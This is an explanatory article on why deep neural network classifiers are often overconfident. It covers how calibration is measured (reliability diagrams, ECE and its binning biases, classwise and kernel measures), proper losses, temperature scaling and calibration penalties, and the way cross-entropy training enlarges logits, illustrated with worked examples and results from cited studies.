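# Why deep classifiers are overconfident, and what calibration losses cost in accuracy

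## What is calibration, and how is it measured?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph to an animal species or a news article to a topic. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, and they return a probability along with the class. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and the share of answers that are correct. A network is overconfident if, for example, it assigns 95% probability to each answer in a batch but only 80% of them are correct. Overconfidence is common in deep networks. Calibration matters when something else depends on the probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when the network that detects obstacles is unsure.

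Researchers have tried to prevent overconfidence by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Testing whether these changes improve calibration but reduce accuracy requires measuring both, and accuracy is easier to measure.

### From raw scores to confidence

For an input with K possible classes, the last layer of the network computes K raw scores, the logits z₁, …, z_K, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

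pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the classes are cat, fox and dog, and the logits for one photograph are 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here cat, and the confidence is that probability, 0.844.

Training adjusts the network to lower its cross-entropy, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. The loss is −log 0.844 = 0.17 if the photograph shows a cat and −log 0.114 = 2.17 if it shows a fox. On test data, the same quantity is usually called negative log-likelihood, or NLL.

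### Perfect calibration and the reliability diagram

A classifier is perfectly calibrated when, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

If a classifier is calibrated, we should expect 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 to be right. We cannot check this directly. Confidence varies continuously, so a finite test set rarely contains enough predictions with exactly the same confidence to estimate their accuracy. Researchers therefore usually group predictions with similar confidence.

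A reliability diagram shows calibration graphically. It divides the confidence range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and plots the accuracy of the predictions in each bin against their average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the top of every bar lies on the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

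### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ the number in bin m, acc(m) their accuracy and conf(m) their average confidence. Take 1,000 predictions, of which 600 have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and 400 have confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.55. Then

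ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09

On average, the stated confidence differs from the accuracy by nine percentage points. The maximum calibration error, a stricter measure, uses only the bin with the largest gap and would be 0.15.

ECE measures the size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but not their direction. If the 400 less confident predictions had an accuracy of 0.85 instead of 0.55, ECE would still be 0.09, but the classifier would be underconfident on that group, overconfident on the other, and slightly underconfident overall (average confidence 0.85, accuracy 0.88). A lower ECE therefore doesn't show that overconfidence is lower unless the paper also reports the direction of the gaps. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *V-ECE* that one can split the error exactly into overconfident and underconfident parts and estimate each separately.

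### The faults of ECE

The altered example also shows that ECE can change with the choice of bins, even when the classifier stays the same. With 15 bins, the groups at 0.95 and 0.70 fall into different bins and ECE is 0.09. With two bins, both groups fall into the upper bin, their gaps partly cancel, and ECE drops to |0.85 − 0.88| = 0.03.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true error, because averaging inside a bin can cancel gaps but not create them. For any set of bins, they construct a problem in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested a recalibrated network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 15 bins, they measured an error of about 0.02, using a root-mean-square version of the gap. With finer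 bins, the measured error was at least twice as large.

Small samples, by contrast, tend to make ECE too high. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 20 predictions at confidence 0.9, it will get 18 right on average, but often 17 or 19 by chance. The average gap between its observed accuracy and 0.9 is about 0.05. With 2,000 predictions in the bin, the average gap would be about 0.005. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance gaps in different bins add up instead of cancelling. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidence scores followed those of a real image network. On samples of 200, the usual ECE with 15 bins was repeatedly large. The bias grows as the true error shrinks, which makes it a particular problem when evaluating methods meant to reduce calibration error.

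They also simulated how much data it takes to tell a miscalibrated classifier from a calibrated one. With confidence spread evenly between 0 and 1, detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Several standard test sets for image classifiers hold 10,000 images, so a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point in ECE between two training losses on such a set may be noise.

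The best number of bins lies between too few, which hides calibration error, and too many, which adds spurious error. Roelofs and colleagues found that this number grows with the sample size, and Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived upper bounds on the bias that can be used to find it. Common practice is to use 15 bins of equal width regardless of sample size. Because deep networks' confidence clusters near 1, most of these bins are of little use. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, note that one or two bins typically contribute most of the score.

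ECE also checks only the probability given to the predicted class. Kumar and colleagues imagine a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else from a long list. The doctor surely cares about the 10%, which ECE leaves out. Pooling all the classes also hides errors. Nixon and colleagues applied histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on other data, to an ImageNet classifier. ECE fell by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but the same measure computed class by class and then averaged fell by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181.

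### Adaptive, classwise and kernel-based measures

Most alternatives to ECE fix one of these faults. Adaptive calibration error sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. In realistic simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that these equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for all three binned estimators they tested. Their own variant also keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises with confidence from bin to bin.

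Classwise measures cover the probabilities that ECE leaves out. Static calibration error, from Nixon and colleagues, bins the probabilities for each class separately and averages over classes:

SCE = (1/K) Σₖ Σₘ (nₘₖ / n) · |acc(m, k) − conf(m, k)|

Classwise calibration requires that, among all inputs given probability p for class k, a share p belongs to class k. Full calibration, also called canonical or strong calibration, is stricter. It requires that, among all inputs given the same vector of K probabilities, each class occurs with the frequency the vector assigns to it. Measuring this by binning is infeasible when K is large, because the number of bins needed to cover the space of vectors grows rapidly with K.

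Kernel-based measures don't use bins. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two predictions are. One family of measures estimates the true class frequencies at a given prediction by averaging the outcomes at similar predictions, weighted by the kernel. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023) built such an estimator in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*. They stress that it is differentiable, unlike a hard assignment to bins, so gradient-based training can use it. Another family, which includes the maximum mean calibration error and the kernel calibration error, measures how strongly a smooth function of the prediction can correlate with the prediction's errors. This is a different quantity from ECE, on a different scale.

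Nixon and colleagues found that the ranking of recalibration methods changed drastically depending on which calibration measure they used. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, object that ECE and an earlier kernel measure both depend on the distribution of a classifier's predictions, which makes classifiers harder to compare. They propose a conditional version of the kernel measure that is less sensitive to that distribution.

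### Proper losses: calibration plus refinement

Even a perfect estimate of calibration error would not show whether a classifier is any good. In a simple example from Kumar and colleagues, a program that always outputs 0.5 on a set of pictures, half cats and half dogs, is perfectly calibrated but useless. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic observe that a classifier can also have the highest attainable accuracy and arbitrarily bad calibration if it assigns probability 1 to every answer it gives.

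Proper losses measure both qualities together. A loss is proper when no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, and strictly proper when every other prediction has a higher one. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected NLL of 0.61 and a forecast of 0.9 has an expected NLL of 0.76. The Brier score is the sum over classes of the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), and its expected values for these forecasts are 0.42 and 0.50. Both losses are strictly proper. Classification error is proper but not strictly proper, because in this example it is 0.3 for every forecast above 0.5. It does not penalize an inaccurate probability once the predicted class is right.

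Every proper loss splits into two parts. Write f for the predicted probabilities and C for the true class frequencies among inputs that receive the same prediction. Then, in the notation of Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*,

expected loss = E[d(f, C)] + E[e(C)]

The first term is the calibration error, a distance d between the classifier's predictions and the true frequencies. For the Brier score, d is the squared distance, and for NLL it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σₖ Cₖ log(Cₖ / fₖ). The second term is the refinement, the uncertainty e that remains after replacing the predictions with the true frequencies. It is Σₖ Cₖ(1 − Cₖ) for the Brier score and the entropy, −Σₖ Cₖ log Cₖ, for NLL. Refinement is low when the classifier separates easy cases from hard ones and one class from another.

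The 1,000 predictions from before make this concrete. Score each with (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and compare three ways of attaching confidence to the same answers:

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Calibration part | Refinement part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.0105 | 0.1530 | 0.1635 |
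| Recalibrated: 0.90 and 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.1530 | 0.1530 |
| Constant: 0.76 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.1824 | 0.1824 |

Accuracy is 76% in every row. Giving every answer the same confidence matches proper recalibration on ECE, but its total loss is worse than that of the original overconfident classifier because it no longer indicates which answers are more likely to be correct. The table also shows that refinement and accuracy differ, though both concern how well a classifier tells cases apart.

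Berta and colleagues proved that refinement equals the lowest loss that any function applied to the finished predictions can reach, and that calibration error is the excess over that minimum. Adjustments made after training therefore cannot lower refinement, which only the network can do during training. Any improvement they make in a proper loss must come from better calibration, so a proper loss is a fair test of them. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *CalArena* on nearly 2,000 pairs of datasets and classifiers. Binning methods ranked well on ECE but made the Brier score worse, often worse than with no correction.

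For losses that change the training, the test is less conclusive because a lower NLL may come from either part. One has to look at accuracy, calibration and the proper loss together, or estimate the two parts separately.

The same theorem can be used to measure calibration error without bins. In the V-ECE work, Berta and colleagues fit a recalibration function on part of the test data and record how far it lowers a suitable loss on the rest. A poor fit can only make the result too small, so the expected value of the estimate never exceeds the true error. To test the method on problems where the true error is known, they trained a separate model on real outcomes to map predictions to probabilities, then drew new labels from those probabilities. On two-class problems, most estimators that fit and score on the same data overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of draws, while the V-ECE variants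 did so in 13 to 34%. On problems with more classes, V-ECE was the most accurate method tested, but it typically recovered only about 72% of the true classwise error. All of these classifiers worked on tabular data, so how the estimators compare on deep image networks is still unknown.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction after training divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

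p = softmax(z / T)

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. With T = 2, the logits of the cat photograph become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. Confidence falls from 0.844 to 0.629, but the predicted class is still cat. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, and so does the softmax, so changing T never changes the predicted class for any input, and accuracy stays the same.

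To find T, one freezes the network and minimises NLL on labelled data held out from training. The search is over one number and takes a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues brought the method to calibration. When they applied it to a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ECE fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. It didn't help on the Reuters news articles, where ECE was already low and went from 0.85% to 0.91%.

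Temperature scaling also leaves refinement unchanged, because the mapping is reversible and predictions that differed before still differ afterwards. Histogram binning, by contrast, gives many different predictions the same value, and Guo and colleagues found that binning methods tend to change predicted classes and hurt accuracy.

Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it cannot correct a classifier that is overconfident on some classes and underconfident on others. Berta and colleagues showed that it removes all calibration error in an idealised case, a linear classifier on two balanced classes with Gaussian data, but real errors can be different. In the CalArena comparison, the best method on average for problems with several classes was structured matrix scaling, which fits a matrix that transforms the logits, under constraints. Plain matrix scaling fits just as many numbers, but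 Berta and colleagues found it little better than temperature scaling. Both matrix methods can reorder the classes, so unlike temperature scaling, they don't guarantee that accuracy stays the same.

### Changing the loss instead

A calibration loss acts during training, so it can change the network's predicted classes, refinement and calibration. Some calibration losses replace cross-entropy with another function of the predicted probabilities and the label. Two examples are focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies easily, and label smoothing, which trains towards softened targets such as 0.9 instead of 1. Neither contains a term that compares confidence with accuracy, so their effect on calibration is indirect.

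A calibration penalty does contain such a term, and training adds it to the classification loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × calibration penalty

The penalty weight λ sets how strongly the gap between confidence and accuracy counts in training. At λ = 0, the network trains as usual. As λ grows, lowering the gap takes precedence over fitting the labels. The extreme case is the program that always outputs 0.5 for cats and dogs, which has a penalty of zero but is no more accurate than a coin toss.

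## Which deep classifiers are overconfident, and by how much?

Overconfidence varies widely between kinds of network. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. The view that modern networks are generally overconfident goes back to Guo and colleagues, who found in 2017 that networks had become far more accurate but were no longer well calibrated.

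### A 5-layer and a 110-layer network

The best-known comparison from 2017 is between two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. LeNet-5, from 1998, has 5 layers. The other network is a ResNet with 110 layers and shortcut connections around layers, which make very deep networks trainable. On CIFAR-100, LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet classified far more photographs correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The table shows these and some other results from the same study, all before any correction.

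| Data | Network | Error rate | ECE | ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 44.9% | 4.9% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 16.5% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | LeNet-5 | 15.6% | 3.0% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.2% | 4.6% | 74% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.3% | 5.5% | 25% |
| Bird photographs, 200 species | ResNet, 50 layers, pretrained on ImageNet | 22.5% | 9.2% | 41% |
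| News articles, 20 topics | Text network, 3 layers | 20.1% | 8.0% | 40% |
| House numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 2.0% | 0.4% | 22% |

The last column is useful because average confidence cannot exceed 100%, so it can exceed accuracy by at most the error rate. The house-number network was wrong on only 2% of its images, which left almost no room for overconfidence, so its low ECE is unremarkable. If the whole gap was overconfidence, the ResNet on CIFAR-10 reached about three quarters of its maximum possible overconfidence and LeNet reached a fifth, even though their ECEs look close. The ImageNet network reached only a quarter, although it was deeper still. The 16.5% ECE on CIFAR-100 was the highest in the study, and most of the networks had between 4% and 10%.

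### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

Guo and colleagues then varied depth and width separately. To test depth, they trained ResNets with 64 filters per layer on CIFAR-100, increasing the number of layers. To test width, they kept the depth at 14 layers and increased the number of filters per layer. In both tests, larger networks tended to make fewer errors but had substantially higher ECE. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

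Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training to keep their distribution steady, which makes deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a 6-layer convolutional network lowered the error slightly but raised ECE, at both high and low learning rates.

Weight decay penalizes large weights, and by 2017 practitioners were using much less of it than before. In a 110-layer ResNet, the error was lowest at an intermediate amount of weight decay. ECE kept falling well past that amount, rising slightly only at the very end, so tuning weight decay for accuracy alone results in too little for the best calibration.

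Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality. Since they changed one setting at a time, their tests are decent evidence that these settings affected ECE in these particular networks. The tests don't show why the settings had this effect, or whether the same would happen in a different design. Guo and colleagues suggested that a large network can fit nearly all its training examples and then keeps lowering its loss by becoming more confident.

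### Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that later, much larger models were not generally worse calibrated, which is evidence against size as the main cause of overconfidence. Two of the best families use no convolutions in the usual sense. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and processes each one using information from all the others, and an MLP-Mixer combines the patches with plain fully connected layers. Before any correction, both were highly accurate on ImageNet and better calibrated than older networks, including the ImageNet networks from 2017. So was BiT, a family of large pretrained ResNets, so good calibration didn't require giving up convolutions.

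Within most families, larger models still had a slightly higher ECE. For example, one ViT had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%, while a larger one had 11.8% and 1.7%. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, a family pretrained on social media images and their hashtags, where larger models had both lower error and lower ECE. But on artificially corrupted images, larger models were better calibrated in most families.

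The direction of such a trend can depend on how ECE is measured. Chance gaps inside bins inflate ECE less for accurate models than for inaccurate ones. When Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error for their BiT models, the slope was positive or negative depending on the number of bins. They used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, while Guo and colleagues had used 15 bins of equal width, so small differences between the two studies mean little.

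What made some families better calibrated than others? Minderer and colleagues could rule out two simple answers:

- **Size.** At any given accuracy, ViTs were better calibrated than BiT models. Making a BiT model larger or smaller traded accuracy against calibration but never brought it level with the ViTs.
- **Amount of pretraining.** They compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data made the models more accurate, but after temperature scaling the ECE of a small BiT model was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. For a larger one it was 2.7%, 3.1% and 2.4%. They also varied the number of images and the number of training steps separately. The number of images had no consistent effect, while longer pretraining raised ECE slightly and lowered the error.

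That left architecture, which they offered only as speculation. They did not vary it on its own, and the families also differed in their training. The same data suggest that training matters too. SimCLR, which learns from images without labels, and ResNeXt-WSL, which learns from noisy hashtags, have ResNet-like designs, but both tended to be worse calibrated at a given accuracy than ResNets pretrained on proper labels. Temperature scaling also brought the BiT results into line with those for the 2017 ImageNet ResNet, so the older ResNet's disadvantage came mostly from its overall level of confidence.

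For many users the remaining differences may not matter much. Minderer and colleagues calculated the cost of using a classifier that can refer doubtful cases to a person at a fixed price. They compared two BiT models, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. At referral rates up to 70%, the more accurate model was cheaper at every cost ratio they tried.

### Later image models are often underconfident

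Most of the models in the 2021 study were slightly overconfident on ordinary photographs and more so on corrupted ones. One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident. Minderer and colleagues noted that it was the only family trained with label smoothing.

Underconfidence has since turned up in other models. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three designs from 2022 and 2023 on ImageNet and found all three underconfident. They were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, and the transformers BEiT and EVA. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an earlier ViT. ConvNeXt's ECE was as large as that of a badly overconfident network from 2017, but it came from underconfidence. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the ViT's to 2.1%.

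On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected and harder test set, the ECE of the three newer models fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Unfamiliar images usually lower accuracy more than confidence, which partly offsets the error in an underconfident model, so the drop in ECE is not evidence of robustness. Temperature scaling fitted on ordinary photographs removes the underconfidence that provides this offset. At the two highest levels of image corruption, it left EVA's ECE 1.8 and 3.4 points higher than with no correction.

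Hekler and colleagues did not separate the possible causes, which include architecture, pretraining data, and training methods such as heavy data augmentation. They repeated the comparison after fine-tuning the pretrained networks (training them further on a new task) on four sets of medical images, with between 780 and about 109,000 images each. ResNet and ConvNeXt were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on every set, and higher error again went with higher ECE. This counts against any general advantage of non-convolutional designs, and it suggests that a pretrained model's calibration on ImageNet does little to predict its calibration after fine-tuning on another task.

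The calibration error of plain ResNets without pretraining has hardly changed. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) trained ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers from scratch on CIFAR-10 and measured ECEs of 3.4%, 3.6% and 4.3%. Guo and colleagues had found ECEs between 3.3% and 4.6% for their ResNets and similar networks on the same data.

### Fine-tuned text classifiers

Overconfidence is easier to find in text classification. The usual text classifier is a fine-tuned encoder, a pretrained network such as BERT that reads the whole text and returns a probability for each class. *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (2026) summarises earlier work that often found BERT-style classifiers overconfident, and most of the recent measurements show the same.

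The encoders in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) needed an average temperature of 2.1 on test texts from their own domain. On a two-class problem, that temperature lowers a confidence of 95% to 80%. With the same correction, two of the encoders still had ECEs of 12.0% and 10.1% on texts from other domains.

Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, trained six encoders, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, to choose from a list of options that changes with each question. They were overconfident on tasks absent from the training data. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports a similar result for an encoder fine-tuned on different amounts of data. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points with 5% of the training examples and by 6.6 points with all of them. ECE ranged from 4.1% to 9.6% without a steady trend,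 and the differences were about as large as those between repeated runs. These figures were measured after fitting temperatures on held-out examples, though only 14 were available with the smallest training set. A simple classifier that counts short text fragments had an ECE of 12.3% to 15.9% on the same task, so poor calibration isn't limited to deep networks.

There are exceptions. According to Stekel, Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters for the same kind of task, was underconfident in an independent test. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) had an ECE of 0.6% or less on three kinds of text and 3.3% on Yelp reviews. As with the house numbers, this may only mean the task was easy.

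Calibration is harder on texts that people disagree about. Dogah tested three BERT-type models on deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentence pairs with 100 human judgments each. The temperature that best matched the models' predictions to the spread of those judgments was roughly 2.2 to 3.5 times the temperature fitted on ordinary single labels. Models corrected with the single-label temperature were therefore still far too confident when compared with the spread of human judgments.

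### Tabular data

Calibration errors are mostly small on tables of numbers and categories. Many of the strongest classifiers for such data are now tabular foundation models, pretrained networks that take the labelled training table as part of their input and need no further training. *TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 of these models with older methods on 160 datasets. The foundation models had a median ECE between 1.8% and 2.7%. The median was about 3% for RealMLP, an ordinary neural network trained separately on each table, and for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees.

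ECE varied widely around the medians. For most of the foundation models, it was around 5% or higher on a quarter of the datasets, and it tended to be higher where the classes overlapped and accuracy was low. Some of the measured error may come from ECE's small-sample bias, because some test sets had only about a hundred rows. Larger training sets went with lower ECE, but that may also reflect this bias, because Zhao and colleagues split every table in half, so a larger training set also meant a larger test set. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

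The good results extend to some data that was not originally tabular. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), tabular foundation models classified inputs that other pretrained networks had turned into lists of numbers. The best of these models had an ECE of 1.9%, compared with 3.7% for the best classical method.

*Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) shows that TabPFN, one of these foundation models, is well calibrated when two classes are equally common but favours the larger class when they are not. Temperature scaling cannot remove this bias. More flexible corrections can worsen calibration when there is little to correct. In a comparison of 21 classifiers on two-class tables, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) found that two standard methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, could make strong modern models worse calibrated.

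## Why does training with cross-entropy make networks overconfident?

After a network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the cross-entropy by making the logits larger. Larger logits make the network more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Guo and colleagues suggested in 2017 that this is one reason large networks are overconfident. Later work has described the process mathematically and tracked it during training.

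### Why the training loss keeps falling

With two classes, the loss on one example depends only on its margin m, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other class:

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

The predicted class is correct whenever the margin m is positive, but the loss keeps falling as m grows. The loss is 0.31 at m = 1, 0.0025 at m = 6 and 0.000006 at m = 12, and it doesn't reach zero at any finite margin.

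If a network classifies all its training examples correctly, the simplest way to raise every training margin at once is to scale up the logits. Doubling them doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example, without changing any predicted class. If some training examples are still misclassified, their margins are negative, and the loss on them grows almost in proportion to the size of the logits. Beyond some scale, this growth exceeds the reduction in loss on the correctly classified examples, so scaling up further raises the total loss. A network that makes no training mistakes can keep lowering its training loss by scaling up, even if it makes many mistakes on test data.

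### A two-class example

Suppose a network classifies all its training examples and 95% of its test examples correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every margin have the same size m, positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. Every prediction then has confidence 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), and

test NLL = 0.95 · log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.05 · log(1 + e^m)

The table shows what happens as the logits grow. Test accuracy is 95% in every row.

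| Margin size | Confidence | Training loss | Test NLL | Part from right answers | Part from wrong answers | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.363 | 0.298 | 0.066 | 0.219 |
| 2.94 | 0.950 | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.049 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.302 | 0.002 | 0.300 | 0.048 |
| 12 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 | 0.600 | 0.000006 | 0.600 | 0.050 |

Test NLL is lowest, at 0.199, when confidence equals accuracy. Increasing the margin to 6 raises it to 0.302, and almost all of that 0.302 comes from the 5% of answers that are wrong.

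The slope of the NLL with respect to the margin m equals confidence minus accuracy. Test NLL therefore falls while the network is underconfident and rises once it is overconfident. The same rule holds for the training loss, but training accuracy is 100%, so the slope is negative at every margin. Minimising the training loss therefore pushes confidence towards 100%, even though the calibrated value for new data is 95%.

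The last two rows also show that as logits become very large, ECE levels off near the error rate because confidence cannot go above 1, while NLL keeps rising by about 0.05 for each extra unit of margin.

### Gradient descent on separable data

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that training produces ever larger margins for linear classifiers when the training data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every example right. Moving the current weights in the direction of any such classifier's weights raises every margin and so lowers the loss, whatever the current weights are. The slope is therefore never zero at any finite set of weights. Gradient descent with small enough steps brings the slope towards zero, which can only happen if the weights grow without limit.

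The margins grow slowly. When a margin m is large, the slope of the loss is about e^(−m), so each step adds roughly that amount to the margin. After t steps the smallest margins are about log t, so training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to them. The training loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t.

While the weights grow, their direction also changes, and only the direction determines which class the classifier predicts. Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction approaches that of the separator with the most room between the boundary and the nearest training examples. This can improve test accuracy long after the training error has reached zero. But if that final separator misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually rises at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. They recommend using validation error instead of validation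 loss to decide when to stop training, which makes sense for accuracy but favours overconfident networks.

The proof extends to cross-entropy with several classes, but it covers deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) covers a broader class of deep networks, those in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. Many standard networks have this property without their bias terms (the constants added in each layer), and L is then the number of layers. Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee 100% training accuracy, the overall size of the weights grows as (log t)^(1/L). This is even slower than in the linear case, but the output scales with the L-th power of the weights, so the logits again grow roughly as log t.

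Lyu and Li also sped the process up by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. A convolutional network trained this way on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, reached a training loss below 10^(−800).

These theorems describe plain gradient descent over very long runs. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, approached a different separator. But the loss lacks a finite minimum whichever optimiser is used, so any optimiser that drives cross-entropy to zero has to enlarge the margins. Weight decay creates a finite minimum because its penalty grows with the weights. This is consistent with the lower ECE that Guo and colleagues measured when they used more weight decay.

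*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows how bad calibration can get with two classes and noisy labels. The labels are drawn at random with probabilities given by a linear model, so even the best classifier makes mistakes. But the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so a linear classifier can still fit every training label, even the noisy ones. The paper measures calibration error as the squared difference between the predicted and true probability for each input, a stricter standard than ECE.

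If gradient descent runs indefinitely, the expected test loss goes to infinity and the calibration error stays above a positive constant. If it stops at the right moment, the calibration error goes to zero as the number of training examples grows, and the test loss approaches the lowest possible value. The right moment depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it.

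Wu and colleagues also linked early stopping to weight decay, another method that keeps the weights small. After t steps of size η, the weights are within 45 degrees of those that minimise the same loss with a weight penalty of strength 1/(ηt). The two sets of weights differ in length by a factor of at most about 3.4.

In this linear setting, early stopping can also improve accuracy. For one class of problems, any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error, while early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many. In the deep networks that researchers have tracked during training, however, accuracy has tended to keep improving while calibration worsened.

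### Training curves of deep networks

Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Test error and test NLL both dropped after 250 epochs (passes through the training data), when the learning rate fell tenfold. NLL then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network had become more accurate in a way that made its probabilities worse.

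Soudry and colleagues ran a much longer test with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10:

| Epoch | Size of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

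The weights doubled in size and the validation loss more than doubled, while the validation error fell by over a quarter. Nearly all of the drop in error came in the first 2,000 epochs. Over the next 2,000, the validation loss rose by another 0.17 and the error barely changed.

Adding parameters can have a similar effect to training longer. In *Theory IIIb*, Poggio, Liao and colleagues (2018) widened a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 until it had far more parameters than training examples. Its test error did not rise, but its test cross-entropy showed some overfitting.

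To find out which examples were responsible, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and measured NLL separately for right and wrong answers. They cut the learning rate to a tenth after epoch 150, and from then on test NLL and ECE both rose. The rise in NLL came only from misclassified images, while NLL on correctly classified ones continued to fall, as in the two-class example.

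The entropy of the predictions also fell throughout training for both right and wrong answers, so the network became more certain of its mistakes. Over the same period, its last-layer weights went from smaller to larger than those of three comparison networks trained with focal loss. This timing fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that the weights caused the drop in entropy.

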